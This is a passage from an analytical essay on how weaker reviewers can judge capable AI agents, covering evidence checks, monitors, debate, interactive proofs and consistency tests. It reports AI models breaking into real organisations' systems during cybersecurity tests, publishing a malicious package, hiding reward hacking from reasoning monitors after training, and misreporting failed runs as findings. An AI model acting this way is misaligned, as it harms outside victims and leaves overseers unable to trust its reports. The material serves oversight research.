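The system marks an obligation as met or violated only if the evidence establishes which, and otherwise leaves it unresolved. Gao tried this on 32 runs in small simulated worlds, 30 of which finished. The system found that the agent had met its obligations in 23 runs and violated them in two. In the other five, the agent needed a trusted reply that never came, and the system left the result unresolved. A separately written checker agreed in all 30 cases. A simpler check, which looked only at whether the agent had reached the goal, counted both the violations and the unresolved runs as failures.

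The success rate therefore lies between 23 and 28 out of 30, or 77 and 93 per cent, provided that each unresolved case has a yes-or-no answer that the evidence doesn't reveal. Leaving out the unresolved cases gives 23 out of 25, or 92 per cent. Leaving them out would be risky for the grid agent's reviewers. Suppose 20 of the agent's 100 decisions were bad and the evidence on 15 of those is missing. Without those 15, the agent scores 80 out of 85, or 94 per cent, so it gains from every bad decision it fails to document. An adverse inference, which counts the missing cases as bad, would bring the score back to 80 per cent.

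Gao also altered 48 copies of the evidence without changing the agents' actions. A common safeguard is to store a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. Checking hashes alone missed 36 faults in which the evidence no longer matched the run, task or test version it was supposed to belong to. For example, a genuine temperature log from Tuesday would pass a hash check even if it were filed under Wednesday.

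For these methods to work, someone must write each obligation in advance as a question with a definite answer, which makes it a rule. An obligation to move the money once can be written this way, unlike an obligation to take reasonable steps. The engineers could still use AgentEval to settle many of the facts they argue about, such as when the agent learned that the line was hot, and then judge for themselves what the agent should have done next.

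### Finding the decisions that matter

A complete record may be too long for anyone to read. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built three sets of software tasks and used them to test whether AI monitors can pick out the decisions a person ought to check and point to the evidence for them.

For one set, Sun and colleagues made five changes to each of several working programs. The programs still passed every existing test but no longer did what their documentation described. One program, for example, should have scored only exact matches but gave credit for answers with a similar meaning. For another set, they deleted requirements from the documentation, so the monitor had to notice program behaviour that nobody had asked for. The last set used 100 real sessions between users and coding agents. They cut each session off before the user gave feedback on a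 decision, and the monitor had to find that decision from what came before. Pairs of human reviewers checked the answer keys and agreed on more than 92 per cent of the items in each set.

The researchers gave eight models either the original material or an organised version of it. A fixed program organises each session by grouping each request with the action that followed and the response, and linking every piece to its source. No language model is involved, so the agent's own summary does not determine what the monitor sees. The organised version raised most of the scores. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, two of the three scores on the altered programs rose, from 0.43 to 0.57 and from 0.46 to 0.67, and the third stayed the same. Even with the organised version, no model scored above 0.73 out of 1 on any measure for the altered programs, or above 0.61 for the real sessions.

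A shortlist with sources would save the engineers a lot of reading, even if it missed some decisions. The altered programs also show that a passing test may prove little about whether an agent followed its instructions. The real sessions are a weaker guide for judges who know less than the agent, because the answer key depends on what users objected to. If an agent made a bad decision that its user did not understand well enough to question, a monitor gets no credit for finding it.

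### When the verdict trains the agent

Developers can use a reviewer's verdicts to train the next version of an agent. Training makes behaviour that scored well more common, including behaviour the reviewer scored well by mistake. The agent can therefore learn to satisfy the reviewer rather than to do the work well.

Suppose the developer trains each new version of the grid agent to imitate the decisions that the engineers approved. At first, 60 per cent of the agent's decisions are reasonable, and the engineers approve 70 per cent of those. Another 35 per cent are unreasonable and have plain reports, and the engineers approve 30 per cent of those. The remaining 5 per cent are unreasonable but have convincing reports, and the engineers approve 90 per cent of those. If each round of training scales the share of each kind of decision in proportion to its approval rate, the shares change as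 follows.

| Rounds of training | Decisions approved | Decisions that are reasonable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 57% | 60% |
| 3 | 71% | 82% |
| 10 | 80% | 49% |
| 20 | 89% | 7% |

The training works for three rounds because it mostly removes bad decisions with plain reports. After that, bad decisions with convincing reports displace good ones. The approval rate rises throughout, so engineers who watched only that rate would think the agent was still improving. The agent does not have to plan this or know anything about the engineers.

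An independent check can reverse the result. Suppose that, for one night in four, the company also checks the agent's report against data the agent did not write, and that this always exposes a bad decision. The engineers would then approve only 67.5 per cent of the bad decisions with convincing reports, compared with 70 per cent of the reasonable ones, so training would favour reasonable decisions. This works only if the engineers can recognise a bad decision from the data.

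Training can change the written reasoning too. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for one of its models, examines a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to what the model wrote while thinking (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

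If the number of shortcuts grew as much as those features did, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. A reviewer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run after the reasoning was no longer visible in this way, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The run was small and did not contribute to any product, so the numbers may differ elsewhere. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the result to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

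A verdict is supposed to influence later conduct, but if engineers penalise an agent for what it admits in its reasoning, it may continue the conduct and just stop admitting it. Courts have this problem to a lesser degree. The engineers could read the reasoning without scoring it and train the agent only on results it did not record itself. But if reading the reasoning leads them to give a decision a lower mark, and they use that mark in training, they still penalise the reasoning indirectly.

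### Four break-ins during safety tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, a review of four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems. Like the engineers, Anthropic had to judge a capable agent that had worked for hours under incomplete instructions and harmed outsiders.

Each case began as a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard test of hacking skill in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but not which systems it was allowed to attack. A mistake in setting up the environment had left it connected to the real internet.

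In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the three cases known at the time as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. The models had been misinformed, and their reasoning described the real systems as part of a simulation, so Anthropic thought they had arguably made a reasonable mistake. Anthropic withdrew that conclusion in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

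In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company. The company's credentials leaked to the model, which used them to enter the company's database.

In its reasoning, the model repeatedly called all this a simulation. To test whether the evidence supported that view, Anthropic showed each tool output from the run, without any context, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence as real only about 1 per cent of the time. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation 72 per cent of the time and otherwise ignored the question. At one point it noted that the repository's protection against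 automated sign-ups looked like the real internet and that, if so, publishing there would be a real attack. But in the same passage it decided that the internet was probably simulated.

The comparison suits a weak judge because it requires no hacking expertise. The fresh copies had the same ability as the agent under review but had not spent hours pursuing its plan. However, a single output seen without context may look more real than it should, because such exercises often contain realistic details.

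### Why Anthropic called the conduct reckless

Misreading the evidence might still have been an honest mistake, so Anthropic asked what Mythos 5 would have done if there had been stronger signs that the situation was real. A court can only guess what a human defendant would have done with different evidence, but a developer can return an AI agent to a chosen moment, change the evidence and run it again.

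In reruns from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package, it wrote that the target might be real about 11 per cent of the time. With stronger signs of a real internet, that rose to about 88 per cent. It went ahead in about 45 per cent of the reruns either way. It stopped publishing by that route only when told unmistakably that the system was on the public internet, and in 22 per cent of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish instead. Anthropic describes recklessness as a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when doing so could lead to harm, and these reruns fit that description. They also make the model's stated belief less important, because changing the belief did not change what the model did.

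In one replay, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 how likely the target was to be real, and it answered 5 per cent. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 per cent. If attacking a real company would cause $100,000 of harm, even a 1 per cent chance means an expected harm of $1,000 under Hand's formula, and pausing to test whether the target was real would cost far less. Mythos 5 never tested this systematically, and Anthropic called the model's assessment negligent as well as biased.

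Anthropic also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent when it had taken three more turns since reading it. In July Anthropic had thought that stating the scope in the instructions would probably have prevented the incidents. These figures suggest that one sentence at the start of a run of almost 1,900 actions might have done less than the company thought.

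The other two models that Anthropic examined closely failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack because the company shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a full replica, but later realised its mistake and stopped.

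In July, Anthropic took that last case as a hopeful sign because only the newest of the three models stopped by itself. But in most of the reruns it kept attacking, so stopping may have been luck. Giving the agent credit for that one stop is outcome bias in its favour. Reruns reduce the bias by showing the judge how the same agent would usually have behaved, which she could not learn from a single night on the grid.

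Reruns have weaknesses as evidence, though. They began partway through a run, when the model had already behaved badly for some time, and it may have just carried on. Anthropic therefore also built new simulations that started from the beginning. In one of them, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. The newer models took the action only after writing that they were in a simulation, which this time was true. It is hard to tell from such a test whether a model would stop if its target were real.

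### A developer as the judge

Because Anthropic owns the models, it could rerun them and examine their internal activity for signs that they did not believe what they wrote, although it found only weak evidence of this. An outsider with only the transcripts could have done neither. But Anthropic also had a stake in the verdict, chose the tests and decided which transcripts to search.

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set from runs that also had internet access. It found the fourth incident in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Preparing for an outside review thus improved the record before the review began. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a simple scan had flagged and found nothing else as serious. The victims could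 not have made up for gaps in the search. By late July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations known to be affected, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

AI models also graded most of the results, and Anthropic's staff could not check every grade. The company trusts comparisons between two versions of a test more than any single percentage, since a grader that is too strict or too lenient affects both versions. This is sensible, but it does not help if the agent's writing misleads the grader. Anthropic tried out new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. These monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated, though they caught the other cases. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

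Despite this, Anthropic says it trusts the written reasoning and the models' answers to questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. A court might prefer a witness to a set of measurements for the same reason. But the agent itself writes the evidence that is easiest to understand, and the answers changed with how Anthropic asked. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13 per cent of its ordinary answers, but in 27 per cent when the question described the answer as a private note that its operators would not read.

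The September verdict was harsher than the one in July, which is some evidence that Anthropic was not just protecting itself. Anthropic still concluded that the incidents involved no new kind of misalignment and that such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use. Those conclusions are harder for outsiders to check than the account of what Mythos 5 did. Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript, but the claim about ordinary use depends on how the models behave in millions of other conversations.

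Outside reviewers have worked under very different terms. In October 2026 METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which concerns a different Anthropic document, from August. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The unused veto can still matter, because readers do not know whether Anthropic would have allowed a more damaging review to be published.

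For the four incidents, Anthropic agreed to give METR much more, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interviews with employees, who may share confidential information. In the same month, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers would also get the same kind of access to internal systems as employees. With that access, reviewers can look for transcripts that the developer did not think to search.

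An outside tester can also produce its own record. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a mistaken belief that it was offline could not explain its actions. The institute did not need Anthropic's transcripts to discover these actions, but it did need access to the model without its usual safeguards. METR's investigation likewise depends on the developer's consent, since its initial agreement lasts eight weeks and both sides must agree to extend it.

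## Whether weaker reviewers can judge stronger AI agents

METR's access to Anthropic's systems will help only if its reviewers can recognise faults. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called this difficulty the informed oversight problem. An overseer has to score an agent's action, but the agent has information about that action that she lacks.

### The copied essay

In the version of Christiano's plagiarism example that *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* discusses, an agent has to write an original critical analysis using a library. If it copies from an obscure book, it knows that it copied and could easily have avoided it. The reviewer has only the essay, so to be sure it is original she would have to compare it with every book. At a minute per book, a million books would take almost two years without a break. She would face the same search even if she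 were smarter than the agent.

*Improbable Oversight* proposes making the penalty larger as detection becomes rarer, following the old rule of dividing the penalty by the probability of incurring it. If the reviewer compares each essay with one book chosen at random from a million, and copying gains the agent one point, a penalty of more than a million points means that copying loses points on average. But an agent that learns from experience would copy about a million times before its first penalty, and until then its training would reward copying. The reviewer also has to recognise the offence when she checks for it, which is easy with a copied paragraph but hard with a badly run grid.

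Christiano also considered having the agent give the reviewer information about how it produced the work, such as which books it opened. The agent can leave the book that matters off a list it writes itself, so the library's loan records would be better evidence.

### Questions a weak judge can settle

Complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require, have proved that a judge with little computing power can test the claims of a prover with unlimited power, even if the prover wants to deceive her. The claims must be precise enough, and she must be able to ask questions.

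For example, suppose the agent claims that if *x* and *y* can each be 0 or 1, the values of 3*xy* + 2*x* + *y* over the four combinations add up to 11. The true total is 9. The judge asks for a formula that gives the total over both values of *y* for any *x*. The true formula is 7*x* + 1, which gives 1 when *x* is 0 and 8 when *x* is 1. The agent can't send it, because the judge would add 1 and 8 and get 9 instead of 11. So it sends a false formula, perhaps 7*x* + 2, which gives 2 and 9 and so matches the claimed total.

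She now picks a random whole number from 0 to 100, say 50, and substitutes it for *x*. The agent's formula commits it to a total of 352, although the true total is 351. She asks for a formula in *y* that adds up to 352, and the agent sends 152*y* + 100. She picks another random number, 7, for which this formula gives 1,164. She then puts 50 and 7 into the original expression herself and gets 1,157, so she knows the agent lied.

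The agent could have escaped detection only by luck. Its false formulas and the true ones are straight lines, and two different lines cross at most once, so each random number has at most a 1 in 101 chance of hiding the lie. Here the judge could have added the four numbers herself more quickly. With 30 variables there are over a billion combinations, but she would need only 30 rounds of questions and one calculation of her own. Choosing from a larger range of numbers would make the agent's chance of escape negligible.

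In the model of legal error, an agent that could predict its judge could exploit her mistakes. Here the judge chooses at random after the agent has committed itself, so greater intelligence doesn't help the agent predict her choice.

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed this method, and in 1990 Adi Shamir used it to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP (interactive proof) is the set of yes-or-no questions that a judge with limited time can settle by questioning an untrusted prover, with a tiny chance of error. PSPACE is the set that a computer can answer with limited memory, however long it takes. "Limited" here means growing no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. Working through every line of play might take longer than the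 age of the universe, but the judge needs to ask the prover only a manageable number of questions.

The judge can do even better with two provers who cannot communicate. László Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that she can then check claims whose written proofs would be exponentially long, and so too long for her to read. A single prover can adjust each answer to the questions it has already heard. With two, the judge can ask one about several passages of the proof and the other about only one of those passages. The second prover does not know what she asked the first, so the safest strategy for both is to answer from one fixed text.

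The theorem lets the provers agree on a strategy beforehand, so it holds even for two copies of the same AI model, provided that neither sees the other's questions. Goldman's novice learns nothing from followers who repeat their leader, but this judge can learn from the copies because she looks for contradictions that would be very likely to appear if the claim were false, rather than counting opinions.

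### A proof that nobody has read in full

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take about 16 years. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

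Lean's checker reads the whole proof and tests each step against fixed rules, without questioning the prover. This is simpler than the protocols above, but it also lets a weak judge rely on a strong agent without trusting it. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several checkers in different programming languages then accepted an inert export of the proof, which malicious code in the original files could not have used to interfere with them.

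In a separate check, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) compiled all 175,187 files and found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

A judge like this is only as reliable as its checking program. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in 2026 of bugs found in Lean's kernel, the small program that has to approve every proof, and in other checkers. AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and some people wondered whether an agent might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless somebody told it to, but built a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof. This made the Lean community a more reliable judge of proofs in number theory without its members having to learn more of the subject.

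People still don't fully understand the argument. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide to it with the help of AI models, but the guide reduces the hypothesis to 13 other statements and does not prove them. Mathematicians care a great deal about understanding the argument, but a court might not, because it only has to reach the right verdict.

Somebody also has to check that the formal statement means what people take it to mean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, shows a few lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would notice that quickly. But the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to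 have checked all the important ones. For about 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who heard only that Lean had accepted the code might have assumed so.

### Why reasonableness is rarely a theorem

The engineers could ask the grid agent for a proof of this kind. The agent might prove that, in a given model of the grid with the 2 a.m. readings, no single line failure would have overloaded another line. A checker could confirm the proof, and the engineers would learn at least as much from it as from the simulation they did not know to ask for.

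Reviewers could not learn from a proof whether the model resembled the real grid or whether the thermometers were accurate. A proof also could not establish that the chance of a blackout was 0.4 per cent rather than 1 per cent, since that depends on the weather and the age of the equipment. The agent could define "reasonable" by Hand's formula and prove from an assumed *P* that leaving the generator off was reasonable, but the whole dispute would then be about whether the assumed *P* was correct.

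A fuller definition might mention what customers expect and which risks the company accepts. It could easily run to thousands of lines, and the engineers would have to check it as carefully as Buzzard wants mathematicians to check their definitions. A complete definition written in advance would also be a rule, as AgentEval's obligations are.

In the example with *x* and *y*, the judge's last step is a calculation she can certainly do. When she reviews whether conduct was reasonable, the last step is usually a judgement, such as whether a forecast was good enough to rely on, and she may get that wrong.

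### Two systems arguing

Debate tries to make the human's final judgement easier. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue for opposite answers in front of a human, who decides which was more truthful and useful. They hoped that lying in a debate would be harder than exposing a lie.

In the grid case, one system might say that the agent was right to leave the generator off because the other lines had spare capacity, the night was calm and a repair crew was close by. The other system disputes only that the night was calm, and the first replies that the forecast predicted light winds. The engineers then only have to check the forecast. If every claim rested on three others and the argument went down ten levels, there would be 59,049 claims at the bottom, but the debate would follow a single path to one of them.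 A debater who knows where the other is wrong can lead the judge to that mistake.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that if both sides of a debate argue perfectly, a judge with limited time can answer any question in PSPACE. Shamir's judge can do the same with a single prover, but only if she can turn the question into polynomials. Debate needs only a judge who can settle the last small dispute, so people can try it on ordinary questions. Debate also fits Milgrom and Roberts's finding that sufficiently opposed interests can make up for a judge's lack of sophistication.

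The first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" used a simple image classifier as the judge, which had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. The judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9 per cent when two debaters, arguing for different digits, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal.

Beth Barnes and Christiano described a weakness in the method in 2020, after running debates between people on physics problems. A dishonest debater can make what they called an obfuscated argument, a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can find. If the argument has 100 steps and one is false, an honest opponent who knows only that the conclusion is wrong has a 1 per cent chance of challenging the false one. She can tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest opponent could say the same about a long argument that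 was correct.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, changes the opponent's task. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns each a probability. The prover then argues that one of these probabilities is too high or too low, and the debate continues on the corresponding claim.

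The estimator no longer has to find the mistake. In a simplified version of the 100-step argument, it could give each step a 99 per cent chance of being true. If the steps were independent, the chance that all of them are true would be only 37 per cent, too low to support the conclusion. To win, the prover has to show that some of the estimates are wrong, which it cannot do reliably if it does not know where the mistake is either. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras prove that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

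The most important assumption is stability, meaning that small errors in the probabilities must not change the conclusion. A chain of 100 steps is unstable, because if the estimator gives each step 98 per cent instead of 99, the chance that all of them hold falls from 37 to 13 per cent. An honest prover with a correct argument like this could therefore lose. Three independent measurements that each show the line had cooled make a much more stable argument. If one is enough, the conclusion is 99.9 per cent certain when each is 90 per cent reliable, and 99.7 per cent certain when each is 85 per cent reliable.

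The grid case is unstable because the two experts' estimates of the blackout risk lead to opposite verdicts. Debate should help more when an agent was clearly careful or clearly careless, and weak judges need help even with some of those cases.

### Tests with weaker judges

Much of the early experimental support for debate comes from studies in which the judges lacked information rather than skill. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues asked judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could prove that a quotation was genuine. Human judges answered 88 per cent of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without help. AI judges answered 76 per cent correctly after a debate and 48 per cent without help.

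Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks that year in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Judges did better with debate than alone when a text was hidden from them, but the results were mixed when they could see everything and found the question difficult. The engineers need help with both problems, and these results suggest that debate would be more useful for finding out what the temperature was than for understanding what it meant.

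People can also bring strong opinions to a debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues asked judges with mainstream or sceptical views to assess claims about Covid-19 and climate change. Judges who heard two AI systems argue were between 4 and 10 per cent more accurate than those who consulted one. This result is useful, but anybody can look up the established answers to such claims, and there is no such answer to look up for decisions that only a superhuman agent understands.

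*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues, measured how oversight changes with the gap in ability. Language models of different strengths played games in which one side tried to get something past the other. The researchers rated general ability in Elo points, the chess rating scale, on which a player 400 points stronger should win about ten games in eleven. They estimated how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap if the overseers could work upwards through models of intermediate strength.

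| Game | Estimated success of oversight at a gap of 400 points |
| --- | --- |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of finding the liars | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| A war game | 9.4% |

Debate did much better than the other games but still failed about half the time, and success became rarer when the system under oversight was even stronger. The games are simple and the percentages come from fitted curves, so they may not apply to real reviews. The engineers' task is probably more like the search for a backdoor than like a debate.

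A weak reviewer can also do worse than no reviewer. If an agent is right 90 times in 100, a reviewer who accepts everything it does is right 90 times. If she overrules it 15 times and is correct in only five of those cases, she corrects five mistakes and introduces ten, so she is right 85 times. In *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Gabriel Recchia and colleagues gave people answers from a system that they knew was usually but not always right, and tested some simple ways of helping them. None had an overall advantage. Showing people arguments for both answers helped when the system was wrong. In a second study, people who researched an answer online became more confident in it even when it was incorrect.

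Recchia and colleagues also reexamined earlier, more hopeful data and concluded that human reviewers had probably done well partly because they knew things the models did not. People have less of that advantage each year.

### Contradictions that anyone can see

A judge who cannot tell whether an answer is right may still notice that two answers cannot both be right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr, 2023) tested AI models for such contradictions. A chess engine far stronger than any human player gave opposite evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 predicted that a sporting record would improve and then worsen, which is impossible. In a test on legal decisions, an AI model granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a felony to his criminal record.

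Reviewers can run all of these checks without knowing the correct answers, and the results give a minimum error rate. If a model answers 1,000 pairs of equivalent questions and contradicts itself on 100 pairs, at least 100 of its 2,000 answers (5 per cent) are wrong.

The engineers could swap the names of two identical lines and see whether the agent's estimate of the risk changes. They could also ask it for the chance of a blackout before four o'clock and the chance of one before six, since the second cannot be lower. Like Anthropic's reruns, these checks work better on software than on people, because a fresh copy of the agent does not remember its earlier answers.

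Passing these checks shows much less about an agent than failing them. An agent that always put the risk at 0.1 per cent would pass both, however dangerous the night was. If a developer trained an agent on the results of the checks, it might learn to make the same mistake in both versions of a question. The checks are useful mainly for showing a judge that she should not rely on an agent when she might have no other way to find out.

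### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Companies already use AI systems to review other AI systems, because no human team could read everything that agents produce. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel and colleagues measured how often language models make the same mistakes, after allowing for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. AI judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. The models' mistakes also became more alike as the models became more capable.

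Shared mistakes can greatly weaken a review. If an agent and an AI reviewer are each wrong about one decision in ten, the agent will make about ten bad decisions in every 100. The reviewer will approve about one of those ten if the two systems' mistakes are independent, but five if they share half their mistakes. Improving both systems may not help much if it mainly removes the mistakes they don't share.

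Two reviewers with different blind spots can estimate how many faults they both missed. If one finds 40 faults and the other finds 30, with 20 in common, then the second found half of the faults the first found. If it also found half of all faults, there are 60 in total, and the two reviewers missed ten. But the more blind spots the reviewers share, the more their lists overlap, and the more the estimate understates what they missed.

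AI systems may also favour their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar bias in six recent models that Epoch AI tested on the group's own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, yet they preferred their own output to better human work.

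Epoch's staff could tell that this was a bias because they were still better than the models at the tasks. Their hand grading also put Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 points, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. If an agent were better than all its reviewers, they would have trouble telling whether its preference for its own work was bias or good judgement.

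In an earlier round of these tests, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their text limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Epoch had already found agents overstating their own research results. A reviewer of modest ability can catch this kind of mistake without understanding the experiment, by asking how many runs stopped because they hit the limit.

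Training may leave fewer mistakes like that one. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when developers optimise agents for human reviewers' approval, the remaining mistakes will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. It adds that AI systems with shared weights, data and training may produce more correlated work than people do. Someone who combined many such results could then be much too confident that a system was safe.

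### Acting only on grounds that people can check

The company could limit the agent to acting on grounds that the engineers can check, instead of trying to raise the judge to the agent's level. The engineers would then only have to decide whether the stated grounds were true and sufficient to justify the decision, not whether it was the best one available. In Christiano's library, the agent would have to show where each idea in its essay came from, and the reviewer would penalize any passage without a source.

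The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, considers a case in which Claude is confident, and correct, that acting against its human overseers would be good. People might agree if they had the same evidence, but they do not have it, and Anthropic wants Claude to be an AI that they "can rightly trust given the evidence they have available". The company accepts that this may sometimes mean losing a good outcome, because it thinks the alternative is too dangerous while people are so poor at verifying AI systems' motives and reasoning.

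This commitment mainly concerns actions that would undermine human oversight. It doesn't require Claude to have reasons that others can check for everything it does, and it leaves Claude much discretion in ordinary work. However, the constitution says that Claude may need to take active steps to make its work easy to oversee, because it works so fast.

How much a broader requirement would cost depends on the decisions it rules out. The agent's new way of balancing the load, which the engineers cannot always follow, saves $900 a night compared with running the generator. If a blackout costs $200,000, the engineers should insist on the generator only if the new method causes a blackout more than about once in 223 nights. They do not know how often it does, but around 670 nights without a blackout would make them 95 per cent confident that the method was worth using. If a failure could cost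 $10 billion, the limit would be about one failure in 11 million nights, and no company could collect a long enough record to check that.

The requirement therefore makes most sense where a mistake would be enormous or irreversible. But forbidding an action can sometimes be the riskier choice. The agent might want to disconnect a city for an hour, at a cost of $5 million, to stop a failure that it predicts will spread across the country and cost $1 billion. Even if the prediction had only a 10 per cent chance of being right, disconnecting the city would save $95 million on average. If engineers made the agent wait until they understood its prediction, it would probably be too late to stop the failure.

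They could agree on the grounds beforehand. For example, the agent could disconnect the city whenever the grid's frequency fell below a certain level, which a separate meter can confirm. This gives the agent a rule for emergencies, but as rules usually do, it ignores early signs of trouble that nobody thought to include, which may be what a more capable agent is best at noticing.

Checkable grounds also leave the agent some room to pursue its own aims. If 20 plans all satisfy the engineers, it can pick the one it prefers for reasons it never mentions. It can also give true grounds and leave out the evidence against them, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor did by choosing what to investigate. An opposing AI system could look for what is missing. It could be useful without always being right, because the engineers would check its objections in the same way. An objection they could not check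 would not help them judge the plan, and they would have to decide in advance whether to treat it as a reason to stop.

Requiring the agent to use only methods that the engineers can follow also prevents the company from collecting the 670 nights of evidence that would justify allowing the new method. The company could try the method on a small grid where a blackout costs $2,000 instead of $200,000. At the break-even rate of one blackout in 223 nights, the expected damage would be about $9 a night. The results would be useful as long as the small grid failed for the same reasons as the large one.
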